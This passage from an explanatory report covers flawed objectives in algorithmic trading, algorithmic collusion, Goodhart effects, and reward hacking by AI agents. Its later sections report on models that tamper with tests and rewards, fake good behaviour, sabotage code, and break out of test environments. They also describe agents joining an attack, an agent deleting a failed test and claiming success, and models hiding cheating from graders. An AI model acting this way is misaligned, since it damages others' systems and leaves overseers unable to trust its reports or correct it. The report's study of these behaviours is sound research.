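| Testing | Guidance from FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, calls for testing before use and after changes | Firms must test algorithms before deployment and before any substantial update |
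| Stop controls | FINRA's guidance recommends a way to disable a faulty system quickly | Firms must be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once |
| Surveillance | Brokers must supervise trading, and exchanges monitor their own markets | Firms must monitor for market abuse and report suspicious orders and trades |

The European standards also require tests that check whether an algorithm works under stress and avoids contributing to disorderly trading. These tests matter for objectives like the 9 percent rule, which can cause disruption without deceiving anyone. Because prices in a backtest don't respond to the system's orders, a useful stress test also needs simulated traders who do.

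A stop control protects the firm that uses it but may hurt the market. In 2010, many firms stopped trading when they reached their own limits on risk, losses or system capacity, or when they suspected that their price data were wrong. They paused at different times and in different ways. Berman describes how shares in Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company, went from a 23 percent loss to a 36 percent loss in a minute because too few people were willing to buy.

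Exchanges have introduced coordinated pauses in trading. The first version stopped trading in a share if its price moved by 10 percent or more within five minutes. A firm still needs its own stop control, and it should decide in advance what happens to a half-finished order and who can restart the system. It should also test what happens if its usual trading partners stop at the same time, a problem that grows when many firms use similar systems.

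### Laws that depend on intent

The US ban on spoofing in futures markets applies only when a trader places an order intending to cancel it. Under CFTC guidance, reckless trading does not count as spoofing. Byrd infers that a system which learns to spoof by accident may not violate the ban. Mizuta cites a similar argument by the legal scholar Gregory Scopino that a person who builds a trading system without meaning to manipulate the market may not be responsible if the system does so.

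Such systems are still subject to the law. The CFTC's broader ban on fraud and manipulation, Rule 180.1, covers reckless as well as intentional deception. A broker can also break rules on supervision or market access without intending to manipulate anything. But investigators may struggle to prove anyone's intent if the developer specified only profit and the system found the tactic itself.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation relies more on effects. Orders can count as manipulation if they give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price, even if nobody intended to mislead. A trader may have a defence if the orders had a legitimate purpose and followed an accepted market practice. The UK's civil rules take the same approach. Criminal cases are harder to bring in both places because prosecutors generally have to prove intent or another guilty state of mind.

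The difference between the US spoofing ban and the European civil rules would matter for a system like Byrd's unrestricted learner. Its developer could argue in the US that nobody intended to cancel the orders, but a European regulator could focus on whether the orders misled other traders.

A developer's knowledge can change the case in any of these places. A firm that discovers manipulation, stops the system and corrects the reward has evidence of a proxy fault. If a firm reads the alerts but leaves the system running because the profits are good, investigators have evidence of intent or recklessness. Firms should keep dated records of the objective, each alert and what they did about it.

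## Many learning systems in one market

A firm can keep such records for its own trading system, but how well a market works depends on every system in it. Each system's reward counts only its owner's profit, not the combined effect of all the systems. All of them can score well while customers overpay, and trading rules that are sensible individually can cause a crash when they interact.

Learning systems may come to avoid competing with each other without anyone telling them to cooperate, which economists call algorithmic collusion. Similar systems may also buy and sell at the same moments, which makes prices unstable.

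### Why rivals may hold back

Suppose two sellers each choose a high or a low price in every round. If both choose the high price, each earns 10. If only one chooses the low price, it earns 14 and its rival earns very little. If both choose the low price, each earns 6. In a single round, a seller therefore earns more by choosing the low price, whichever price its rival chooses.

Over many rounds, a seller that cuts its price also has to reckon with the rival's response. Suppose the rival then charges the low price for ever. Let γ be the discount factor for each round's delay. Holding back is at least as good as cutting when

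10 / (1 − γ) ≥ 14 + 6γ / (1 − γ),

which simplifies to γ ≥ 0.5. With γ = 0.95, holding back is worth 200 and cutting is worth 128.

Milder punishment can also keep prices high. A price cut gains 4 now and costs 4 in each round of low prices that follows. If the low prices last for two rounds, not cutting is at least as profitable when 4γ + 4γ² ≥ 4, which requires γ to be at least about 0.62.

The sellers don't have to talk to each other or understand this reasoning. A system rewarded for total profit only has to learn, by trial and error, that low-profit rounds follow price cuts. Its objective matches what its owner wants, and the customers bear the loss. The problem is therefore a conflict between the owner's aims and the customers', not a faulty proxy.

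### Pricing algorithms that learned to punish

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested whether simple algorithms would discover this. They simulated two competing firms that set prices using Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each algorithm kept a table of the estimated long-run value of each price, given both firms' last prices, and updated one entry after each round. With 15 possible prices, the table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The algorithms chose prices at random at first and experimented less over time.

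The researchers measured collusion by the share of the possible extra profit that the firms captured:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

In the earlier example, an average profit of 9.4 would give Δ = (9.4 − 6) / (10 − 6) = 85 percent. Δ was between 70 and 90 percent across a wide range of settings for how fast the algorithms learned and how much they experimented.

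High prices alone don't prove collusion, because badly trained algorithms may have failed to find a better price. But these algorithms responded to a price cut by charging low prices for a limited time and then gradually returning to high ones. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor, so that future profits counted for less, the extra profit mostly disappeared. At a discount factor of 0.35, Δ was 16 percent, and the coarse grid of prices could account for most of that. Algorithms with no memory of past prices, which cannot retaliate against a price cut, also set almost competitive prices.

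Collusion weakened but persisted in harder conditions. It remained substantial with three or four firms. Large random changes in demand cut Δ from 85 to 70 percent, and a competitor that entered and left at random brought it below 60 percent.

### Trading on less than they know

Speculators in financial markets hold back by trading less on what they know. Suppose two speculators know that a share is worth $12 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by $1.

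| | Shares each buys | Rise in price | Remaining error in price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 | $8 | $4 | $16,000 |
| Both hold back | 3,000 | $6 | $6 | $18,000 |
| One holds back | 4,000 and 3,000 | $7 | $5 | $20,000 and $15,000 |

The speculators earn 12.5 percent more by holding back, and the price ends up further from the share's true value. Each speculator would still gain in the short run by buying more.

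*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which Q-learning speculators trade alongside traders who buy and sell at random, investors who ignore short-term news, and a market maker who sets the price. When there was little random trading, the speculators captured about 75 percent of the possible gain from collusion and earned about 10 percent more than they would have under competition.

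The speculators reached this outcome by learning to punish one another. Once training ended, the researchers disturbed the price to see how the speculators would react. They ignored a tiny disturbance, but after a larger one they all traded aggressively for a round or two before returning to restraint. When the speculators could not remember the previous round's price, they could not learn to punish, and the extra profit fell to zero.

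Speculators can punish rivals only if they can tell from the price what those rivals did, so punishment should fail in a market full of random trading. It did fail there, but the speculators still earned more than under competition because they had all wrongly learned to avoid bold orders. Suppose a bold order earns 16 half the time and loses 10 half the time, an average gain of 3, while a cautious order always earns 2. A learner tries each once and then repeats whichever has the better average so far. If its first bold order loses, it never places another. If the first one wins, it keeps placing bold orders and soon finds out that they are worth much less than 16. Experience therefore corrects overestimates of bold orders but not underestimates, and at least half of these learners end up cautious. When every speculator makes this mistake, they all earn more than if they had all been bold.

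Dou and colleagues call the punishment route "artificial intelligence" and the shared bias "artificial stupidity". The systems pursue their objective well only in the first case. A speculator with the learning bias could raise its own profit by trading more aggressively, so its training has failed by its owner's standard, even though all the owners benefit from the shared bias.

The harm to the market is similar either way. As collusion increased, prices became less accurate and the market less liquid. The speculators' profits came mostly from the investors who ignored news, although informed traders would have taken most of that money under competition too.

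### Do the simulations describe real markets?

Aaron Brown, a finance writer, rejects the word "collusion". In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) asks how there can be secret agreements without agreements, or wrongdoing without intent. Dou and colleagues agree that existing antitrust rules, which look for communication or shared intent, largely miss such behaviour. Brown's point about the law is fair, but investors trade at worse prices whether or not the behaviour is called collusion.

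Training time is a more practical objection. Calvano and colleagues' algorithms typically needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which is 19 months if a round lasts a minute. But prices began to rise much earlier, and newer methods learn faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that a more advanced algorithm that can choose any price could reach collusion within 50,000 rounds, or five weeks at the same pace. The result was not reliable, since the punishments made a one-round price cut unprofitable in only 36 percent of simulations.

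The simulated speculators in Dou and colleagues' study needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to learn. At a thousand rounds per second, that would take between one trading day and more than eight years. Learning would take even longer in a real market, because the simulation revealed each asset's true value at the end of every round.

Firms can shorten the wait, though not eliminate it, by training their systems in simulation, as hedge funds often do. A system trained against one set of rivals may not cooperate with another. When Calvano and colleagues paired their trained algorithms with new partners, Δ dropped from 85 percent to about 20 percent, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

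Critics also doubt that results from such simple algorithms will carry over to better ones. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, notes that some of the earlier results break down with noise, and suggests that more thorough exploration could make collusion harder. Dou and colleagues' work answers the point about noise, which changed how their speculators colluded but did not stop them. The effect of more thorough exploration remains an open question. Collusion did weaken under both routes as the number of speculators rose towards nine.

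Language models may need hardly any training to collude. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had language models set prices in a simulated market and found that the models quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. A company could therefore end up with a system that colludes without having rewarded it for profit over millions of rounds.

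Evidence from real markets is thinner and concerns shops more than exchanges. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it, and stations without local competitors saw no increase, which suggests weaker competition. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) objects that field studies can't separate collusion from better pricing models introduced at the same time. The result for German stations without competitors weakens that objection, but the researchers had to infer which stations used the software. None of this work documents learning systems colluding in a live financial market.

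### Shared mistakes and simultaneous selling

Markets can produce accurate prices from inaccurate traders, provided their mistakes cancel out. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that this may fail when systems learn from similar data or run on the same underlying model. If n traders each have a typical error of σ, and the correlation between any two traders' errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is

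σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n).

If 100 funds each have a typical error of $10, their average is off by about $1 when the errors are independent and about $5 when the errors have a correlation of 0.25. With that correlation, increasing the number of funds to 10,000 hardly improves the average.

Similar objectives can turn a small price fall into a large one even if every fund values the shares correctly. Suppose ten funds hold the same shares, and each sells everything once the price has fallen by 5 percent. Each sale takes another 2 percentage points off the price, so a 5 percent fall triggers all ten sales and becomes a 25 percent fall. If the funds instead sold at falls of 5, 8, 11 percent and so on, the first sale would bring the fall to 7 percent and the selling would stop. Setting the limits at 5, 6, 7 percent and so on would not help, because the early sales would still trigger the rest. Any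 of these rules would protect a fund that was the only one using it.

An episode of this type occurred in August 2007, when many hedge funds with similar computer-driven share strategies lost heavily within days. Khandani and Lo, in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, argue that a large fund probably sold in a hurry, causing losses at funds with the same holdings and making them sell too. This did not require learning systems. AI could make such episodes more common if many firms buy models from the same few suppliers, or less common if it helps each firm find its own strategy.

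### Profit from stress

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes how trading models might learn that they make more money when markets are under stress, and then "take actions actively to increase the likelihood of such events". The Bank attributes such dangers to firms that lack the information or incentive to consider the whole system.

A profit objective can easily favour tactics that make market stress more likely. Suppose a trading firm earns $100,000 on a calm day and $1 million on a stressed one, when others will pay a lot to trade quickly, and 1 percent of days are stressed. Its system learns to withdraw offers at fragile moments, which costs the firm $5,000 a day but raises the chance of stress to 2 percent. The expected gain is 0.01 × $900,000 = $9,000 a day, so the tactic adds $4,000 a day to expected profit. If a stressed day costs everyone else $50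 million, the tactic also adds $500,000 a day in expected harm, none of which is included in the system's reward.

A system would struggle to learn this from daily experience. To detect a rise from 1 to 2 percent reliably, it would need roughly 2,300 days with the tactic and 2,300 without it, about 18 years of trading in total. It could learn more easily from simulated training, which can supply that many days very quickly, or from small disturbances within a day, which are much more frequent than crises. A firm should therefore check how much of a system's simulated profit comes from stressed periods, and whether those periods become more common when the system is trading.

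The Bank of England presented this as a scenario and cited no actual case. In April 2025 it wrote that autonomous AI trading models did not yet appear to be widely used. AI agents have since begun to trade for brokers' customers, but evidence from live markets remains scarce.

### What regulators worry about in 2026

Most official warnings in 2026 concern other dangers. In a letter, the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the financial system for the G20 countries, called cyber risk from advanced AI the "most immediate concern", according to Martin's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (2026). Its chair, Andrew Bailey, also warned in the letter that markets remain vulnerable to a disorderly fall. The Bank of England's July report emphasised cyber attacks and the high share prices of AI companies, as AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks*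 (2026) describes.

A November study by the European Central Bank found that banks and asset managers can share a risk even when they use AI for different tasks, because they rely on the same few providers of models and cloud computing, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). In a March 2025 report, IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, had also listed dependence on outside suppliers among the main risks, along with malicious use and faulty models and data.

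Herding remains a concern for industry and regulators. The Bank of England reports that when the International Monetary Fund (IMF) asked people in the industry about generative AI in capital markets, they most often cited herding and market concentration as risks. In April 2026, responding to criticism from Parliament's Treasury Committee that it had taken a "wait-and-see" approach, the Bank said it was working with other countries on how AI agents might affect trading. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank's tests would focus on herding.

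These warnings mix things that have happened with things that might.

| Danger | Observed | Still a scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Selling that feeds on itself | The 2010 crash, involving a program with fixed rules | A crash that learning systems cause |
| Correlated positions | Hedge fund losses in August 2007 | Many AI systems selling together because they share a model |
| Shared suppliers | The CrowdStrike software failure of July 2024, which disrupted some banking and payment services | The loss of a widely used AI model halting urgent payments |
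| Collusion | Simulations, and disputed evidence from petrol stations | Learning systems colluding on a live exchange |
| Seeking out stress | No known case | A system that learns to cause stress for profit |

### The case for learning systems

Automated trading has a good record in ordinary conditions. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) studied the New York Stock Exchange's introduction of automated price quotes in 2003. The exchange phased them in share by share, so the researchers could compare shares with and without them. For large companies, more algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices and made quotes more informative.

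Learning systems might extend these gains. The Bank of England expects AI to help prices reflect new information faster and to help firms manage their risks better, so that fewer of them have to sell in a hurry. It also cites the Financial Stability Board's point that managers could use AI to tailor portfolios more closely to each client, which would make clients' holdings less alike.

The 2003 evidence comes from algorithms that mostly followed fixed rules, so it may not apply to systems that learn from each other. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) summarises a simulation by Cont and Xiong in which market makers trained by reinforcement learning kept the gap between buying and selling prices above the competitive level. Prices could also improve on ordinary days while crashes get worse. The Bank of England cites an argument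 by Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, that a market of autonomous AI traders might use information more efficiently but withstand shocks less well.

### Changing the objective or changing the market

A designer could make collusion harder by shortening a system's horizon or removing rivals' past prices from its memory. Both changes reduced collusion in Calvano and colleagues' simulations. But Dou and colleagues warn that limiting an algorithm's memory or complexity can make the shared learning bias worse, and in their noisy market the length of the horizon made almost no difference. A firm also has little reason to give up the profit from collusion unless a regulator requires it.

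To look for punishment directly, regulators could obtain a company's algorithm and test it in a replica of its market, as Calvano and colleagues suggest. An investigator could force one system to cut its price and watch whether the others retaliate. This test would miss the shared learning bias, because those speculators didn't react when a rival deviated. The investigator would also have to compare their profits with an estimate of competitive profits.

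The designer can more easily reduce the incentive to cause stress by changing the reward. In the earlier example, the tactic stops paying if the designer subtracts at least $400,000 from the reward on every stressed day, because the extra 1 percent chance of stress then lowers the system's expected reward by at least $4,000. With a $400,000 deduction, the system would still earn more on stressed days than on calm ones. Too large a deduction would discourage it from trading in a crisis, when the market most needs buyers.

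Circuit breakers pause trading across the market without changing any system's objective. US exchanges generally pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day, pause again at 13 percent and close at 20 percent. The 7 percent pause took effect on four days in March 2020. A pause gives buyers time to arrive and people time to check their systems, but the ten funds with identical limits would still try to sell when trading resumed. A learning system might also sell earlier to avoid being caught by the pause. Circuit breakers don't protect against collusion, because it need not cause any sudden movement in prices.

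Model diversity addresses correlated selling closer to its source, but buying from different suppliers doesn't guarantee that diversity. Models from different companies may have learned from the same data, and even dissimilar models may sell together if their owners set the same loss limit. Supervisors would learn more by running firms' systems through the same simulated shock and measuring how many sell at once. No firm can run this test alone, because none has access to its rivals' systems.

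Publishing total market positions, as the FSB has proposed, would let firms see when a trade has become crowded. But punishment worked in Dou and colleagues' market only when prices revealed what rivals had done, so more detailed information about positions might also help colluding systems detect a rival that had started trading more aggressively.

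## How the risk grows with capability

More detailed market data would help colluding systems only if they learned well enough to use it, and some of the failures described earlier also depended on skill. For example, Krueger and colleagues' simulated recommenders caused extra shifts in users' interests only if they predicted clicks well. A more capable system searches through more policies and carries out the chosen one more precisely. Whether this makes a flawed objective more dangerous depends on the kind of flaw.

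### What a longer search finds

Suppose a designer scores several policies and deploys the one with the highest score. Each score M is the policy's true value V plus an error E:

M = V + E.

Suppose V and E are independent and normally distributed, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Value and error then contribute equally to high scores, so a policy that scores M is worth M/2 on average. The best of 10 policies scores about 2.18 and is worth 1.09, while the best of 1,000 scores 4.58 and is worth 2.29. The gap between score and value more than doubles, but the longer search still produces a better policy.

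That changes if some errors are rare but very large. Suppose one policy in 1,000 also triggers a measurement fault that adds 100 points to its score, regardless of the policy's true value.

| Policies searched | Winner's score, normal error only | Its true value | Winner's score, with rare faults | Its true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 3.2 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 12.7 | 1.61 |
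| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 65 | 0.97 |

If the designer searches 1,000 policies, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one has the fault and is selected because of it. On average, the selected policy is slightly worse than one selected from 10, but its score is about 20 times as high.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that whether selecting policies for higher scores improves their true value can depend on how likely very large errors in the score are. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the size grows. A longer search then keeps finding larger and rarer faults. Suppose the error is independent of true value. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value, then as a designer demands higher and higher scores, the average true value of the policies that qualify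 falls back to that of a policy picked at random. If the error has a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, the average true value keeps rising.

Developers of chat assistants usually try to contain errors in the reward by penalising the trained model for departing from the original one. Training then maximises

average reward − β × D,

where D, the KL divergence, measures how far the new policy's choices differ from the original model's, and β sets the size of the penalty. Heavy-tailed error can defeat this penalty, because a policy can behave normally almost all the time and very occasionally collect a huge score. Suppose the original model writes an answer that scores 1 million once in a trillion answers. A new policy that does so once in 100,000 answers gains 10 points of average reward, while D rises by less than 0.0002. Nearly all its answers are no better than before.

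The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked safer than this. Their scores were mostly consistent with light tails. A search for high-scoring text found only small gains, and those came from strings that the original model would almost never write. But the proof that light tails are safe assumes that errors are independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that this assumption holds in practice.

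A reward with an upper limit also prevents this failure. Raghu and colleagues capped the lactate term in the sepsis formula for a similar reason, but applying the cap to the change in lactate created a different loophole. Feeds and markets may need such limits more than chat assistants do. A few posts attract far more likes than the rest, and a few days can account for much of a trading strategy's profit, so errors in scores built from these data may well have heavy tails.

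A longer search can also do harm even without random error. Kwa and colleagues cite a scenario from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) in which the objective leaves out some things people value, and everything they value draws on the same limited resources. Suppose a ward has 100 nursing hours to divide between discharging patients, which the hospital measures, and bedside care, which it doesn't. The true value is the square root of the hours spent on discharge plus the square root of the hours spent on care, but the score counts only the discharge term.

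| Hours on discharge | Hours on bedside care | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75 | 5.0 | 13.7 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 75 | 25 | 8.7 | 13.7 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

A weak optimiser that starts at 25 hours and reaches 50 improves both the score and the ward. A stronger one continues to 100 hours and leaves the ward worse off than it was at 25. More data would not help, because the hospital already measures discharges perfectly.

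### Larger models on flawed rewards

Pan and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on this question in 2022, with reinforcement learning systems that are tiny by today's standards. They used four simulated settings: driving on a busy highway, setting pandemic restrictions, playing the Atari game Riverraid and giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. For each of nine flawed proxies, they trained neural networks of different sizes, where the largest was 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest. They then scored the policies on the true reward.

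| Setting | Flaw in the proxy | Did larger models lower the true reward? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed in place of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
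| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

Larger models did worse on the true reward in five of the nine cases. In four of these, the true reward fell sharply once the model passed a certain size, because the larger model behaved in a different way. Pan and colleagues call such a change a phase transition.

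In one example, a self-driving car joining a highway was rewarded for average traffic speed as a proxy for short journeys. Smaller models merged and slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger models stopped the car on the ramp. Suppose 90 cars on the highway travel at 50 km/h when ten others merge at 40 km/h, and at 60 km/h when those ten stop on the ramp. Stopping the ten cars raises the average speed from 49 to 54 km/h, even though their passengers never reach their destinations.

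A developer who had tested only the smaller models would have had little warning of this. Pan and colleagues therefore argue that extrapolating from past trends is not enough to show that a larger system is safe, and propose anomaly detectors to catch such changes.

The researchers also varied kinds of capability other than model size. When they let the cars control their acceleration more finely, the proxy score stayed about the same but the true reward fell. Giving the pandemic system better information through more widespread infection testing also tended to lower the true reward slightly. The Riverraid proxy that undervalued smooth movement had looked harmless across model sizes, but with longer training the true reward rose and then fell.

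Most of the proxies that led to hacking had looked reasonable when judged by their correlation with the true reward. Pan and colleagues calculated this correlation early in training and again when the proxy score was highest. It weakened with training but usually stayed high, and it was negative in only one of the environments they examined, the one that rewarded average speed at the merge. Proxies with a very high correlation did not produce hacking. A merely good correlation in past records is therefore weak evidence that a proxy will not be hacked.

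Whether two of the five cases count as failures depends on whose goal is used to judge them. In the pandemic setting, the larger model imposed restrictions earlier and so kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because restrictions without visible illness could provoke unrest, but a public health official might consider it good policy.

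In the insulin setting, the larger model reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, which the proxy measured, but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues found that its treatment cost more overall, at $0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit. At those prices, one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units, so the larger model must have used more than that many extra units for each visit it prevented. The larger model did better for a doctor trying to protect the patient's health, but a patient who struggles to pay for insulin may prefer the cheaper treatment, and Pan and colleagues used that patient's costs as the true reward. The larger model therefore served one legitimate goal at the expense of another, rather than exploiting a mistake in how anyone measured health.

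The three remaining failures are hard to dispute, but all occurred in the same traffic simulator. The experiments show that greater capability can turn a tolerable proxy into a harmful one, sometimes suddenly. They don't show how often this will happen elsewhere.

### Reward hacking in current AI agents

AI companies now train language models as agents that write code and operate software over many steps. Much of the reward comes from automated tests. An agent can pass a test by solving the task or by tampering with the test, and an agent skilled at programming can tamper in many ways.

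*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Hubinger and colleagues, 2025) examines what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training. As they expected, the model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious people, fake good behaviour and attempt sabotage, including in the code for the study itself. According to the researchers' summary, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, this wider misbehaviour began at the exact point where the model learned to cheat.

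IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* reports that safety training on ordinary conversations made a model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable removed nearly all its other misbehaviour, though it still cheated. A plausible explanation is that a model learns to disregard instructions in general if it cheats against them, but not if it has permission to cheat.

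Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an August follow-up in which the company deliberately trained a large model on 80 real tasks that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's released models did not go nearly as far in the same simulations. The company concludes that substantial reward hacking in training can make a model willing to cause harm to complete a task, though it does not consider cheating the only cause of misbehaviour.

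Anthropic also found it hard to keep flawed rewards out of its training. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training for Claude Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to a reviewer nobody had mentioned and adding more and more disclaimers to score better on a reward for honesty. By spring, staff were producing training tasks faster than the company could check them. Anthropic froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of its tasks for problems ranging from loopholes to simple breakage. Its monitors had already flagged some of the faulty tasks, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

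More training can also make a model more sensitive to its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety research group Apollo Research, defines a reward-seeking model as one whose behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One set implied that the grader rewards completing a task by any means while OpenAI's leaders demand honesty, and the other implied the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

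| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

These figures come from Apollo Research's *All Science Papers*. The late-stage model looked much more honest than the earlier one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it did not. Both versions came from the training of o3, an older OpenAI model, before any safety training, so neither was a product that customers used.

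Agents' attempts to learn how they are graded have also led to real damage. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a security test joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

### How often released models cheat

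The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five models simulated hacking exercises, with rules on how they could find a hidden code. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any action outside those rules as cheating, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that each model made 475 attempts. The three OpenAI models tried to cheat in 11.4 to 14.1 percent of attempts, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 9.1 percent and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent.

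If the attempts are independent, each figure has a margin of error of two to three percentage points, so the ranking of models within each company means little. AISI found no clear trend with capability and suspects that training methods matter more. Its monitor may also have missed some cases of cheating. Asking the models could not replace the monitor, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

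The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, covers newer models and more ordinary work. Its reward hacking test places agents in 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which they cheat. Gray Swan had run this test on 20 models by December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

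| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Newer models from the same company often do much better. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, and Google's Gemini 4 models all scored below 20 percent, against 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. However, the estimates are imprecise, with Gray Swan's range for Opus 5.5 running from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

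These rates depend partly on the tasks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how one model did on Gray Swan's test. The model never broke the rules in five attempts at a hacking exercise it could solve within them, but it broke them in four out of five attempts when the only solution lay outside them. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) compared eight models on 20 coding tasks and found that more of the models tended to cheat on harder tasks. A low rate on solvable tasks could therefore rise when a deployer gives an agent work beyond its ability or mistakenly asks for something impossible.

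Instructions not to cheat reduce cheating, but not reliably. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 security tasks. Forbidding cheating and spelling out the consequences cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more under the stricter instructions. The cheating also shifted from searching for published answers toward probing the test's own systems.

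Evidence from ordinary use is scarcer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found serious misreporting of success in about 2 percent. In one of these, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. Serious attempts to avoid monitoring were about as common.

### Better understanding or better concealment

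A more capable model can better understand what people want, which should make it less likely to confuse a high score with success. If it also tries to do what they want, cheating should become rarer as models improve. But a more capable model can also learn which kinds of cheating graders detect and avoid only those. Either would produce the low rates at the top of Gray Swan's table.

The best evidence for the optimistic account comes from models that clearly could cheat but rarely did. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models to cheat on coding tests, then showed samples of the resulting code to other models working on their own tasks. When each model saw ten samples from the more influential of the two cheating models, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the trick in 85 percent of its submissions and Gemini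 3.1 Pro in 77 percent. Most of the weaker models hardly ever copied it, possibly because they could not recognise or reproduce it. GPT-5.5 copied it in only 0.4 percent of submissions, which lack of skill can't explain, so being able to cheat did not always lead a model to do so in these tests.

Gray Swan also keeps its test questions private, which makes it harder for a company to train a model on the exact test. Anthropic found that more training on good conduct reduced biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue with its task.

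Two findings suggest that models may conceal their cheating. Højmark and colleagues found that a model's honesty can depend on what it expects the grader to reward. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) adds that models with low cheating rates may cheat more subtly. When two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, cheated, they usually wrote training examples from the test questions. The GPT models cheated much less often, and in three of their four cases they repeated the same experiment with different random starting points and reported the best result. This is the selection problem described at the start of this section, and it is hard to detect from the final score alone. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern.

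Imperfect detection can make an improvement look larger than it is. Suppose a grader catches 90 percent of crude cheating and 10 percent of subtle cheating. Before training, an agent cheats crudely in 10 percent of tasks and subtly in 1 percent. After training, it cheats crudely in 1 percent and subtly in 5 percent.

| | Actual cheating | Detected cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11% | 9.1% |
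| After training | 6% | 1.4% |

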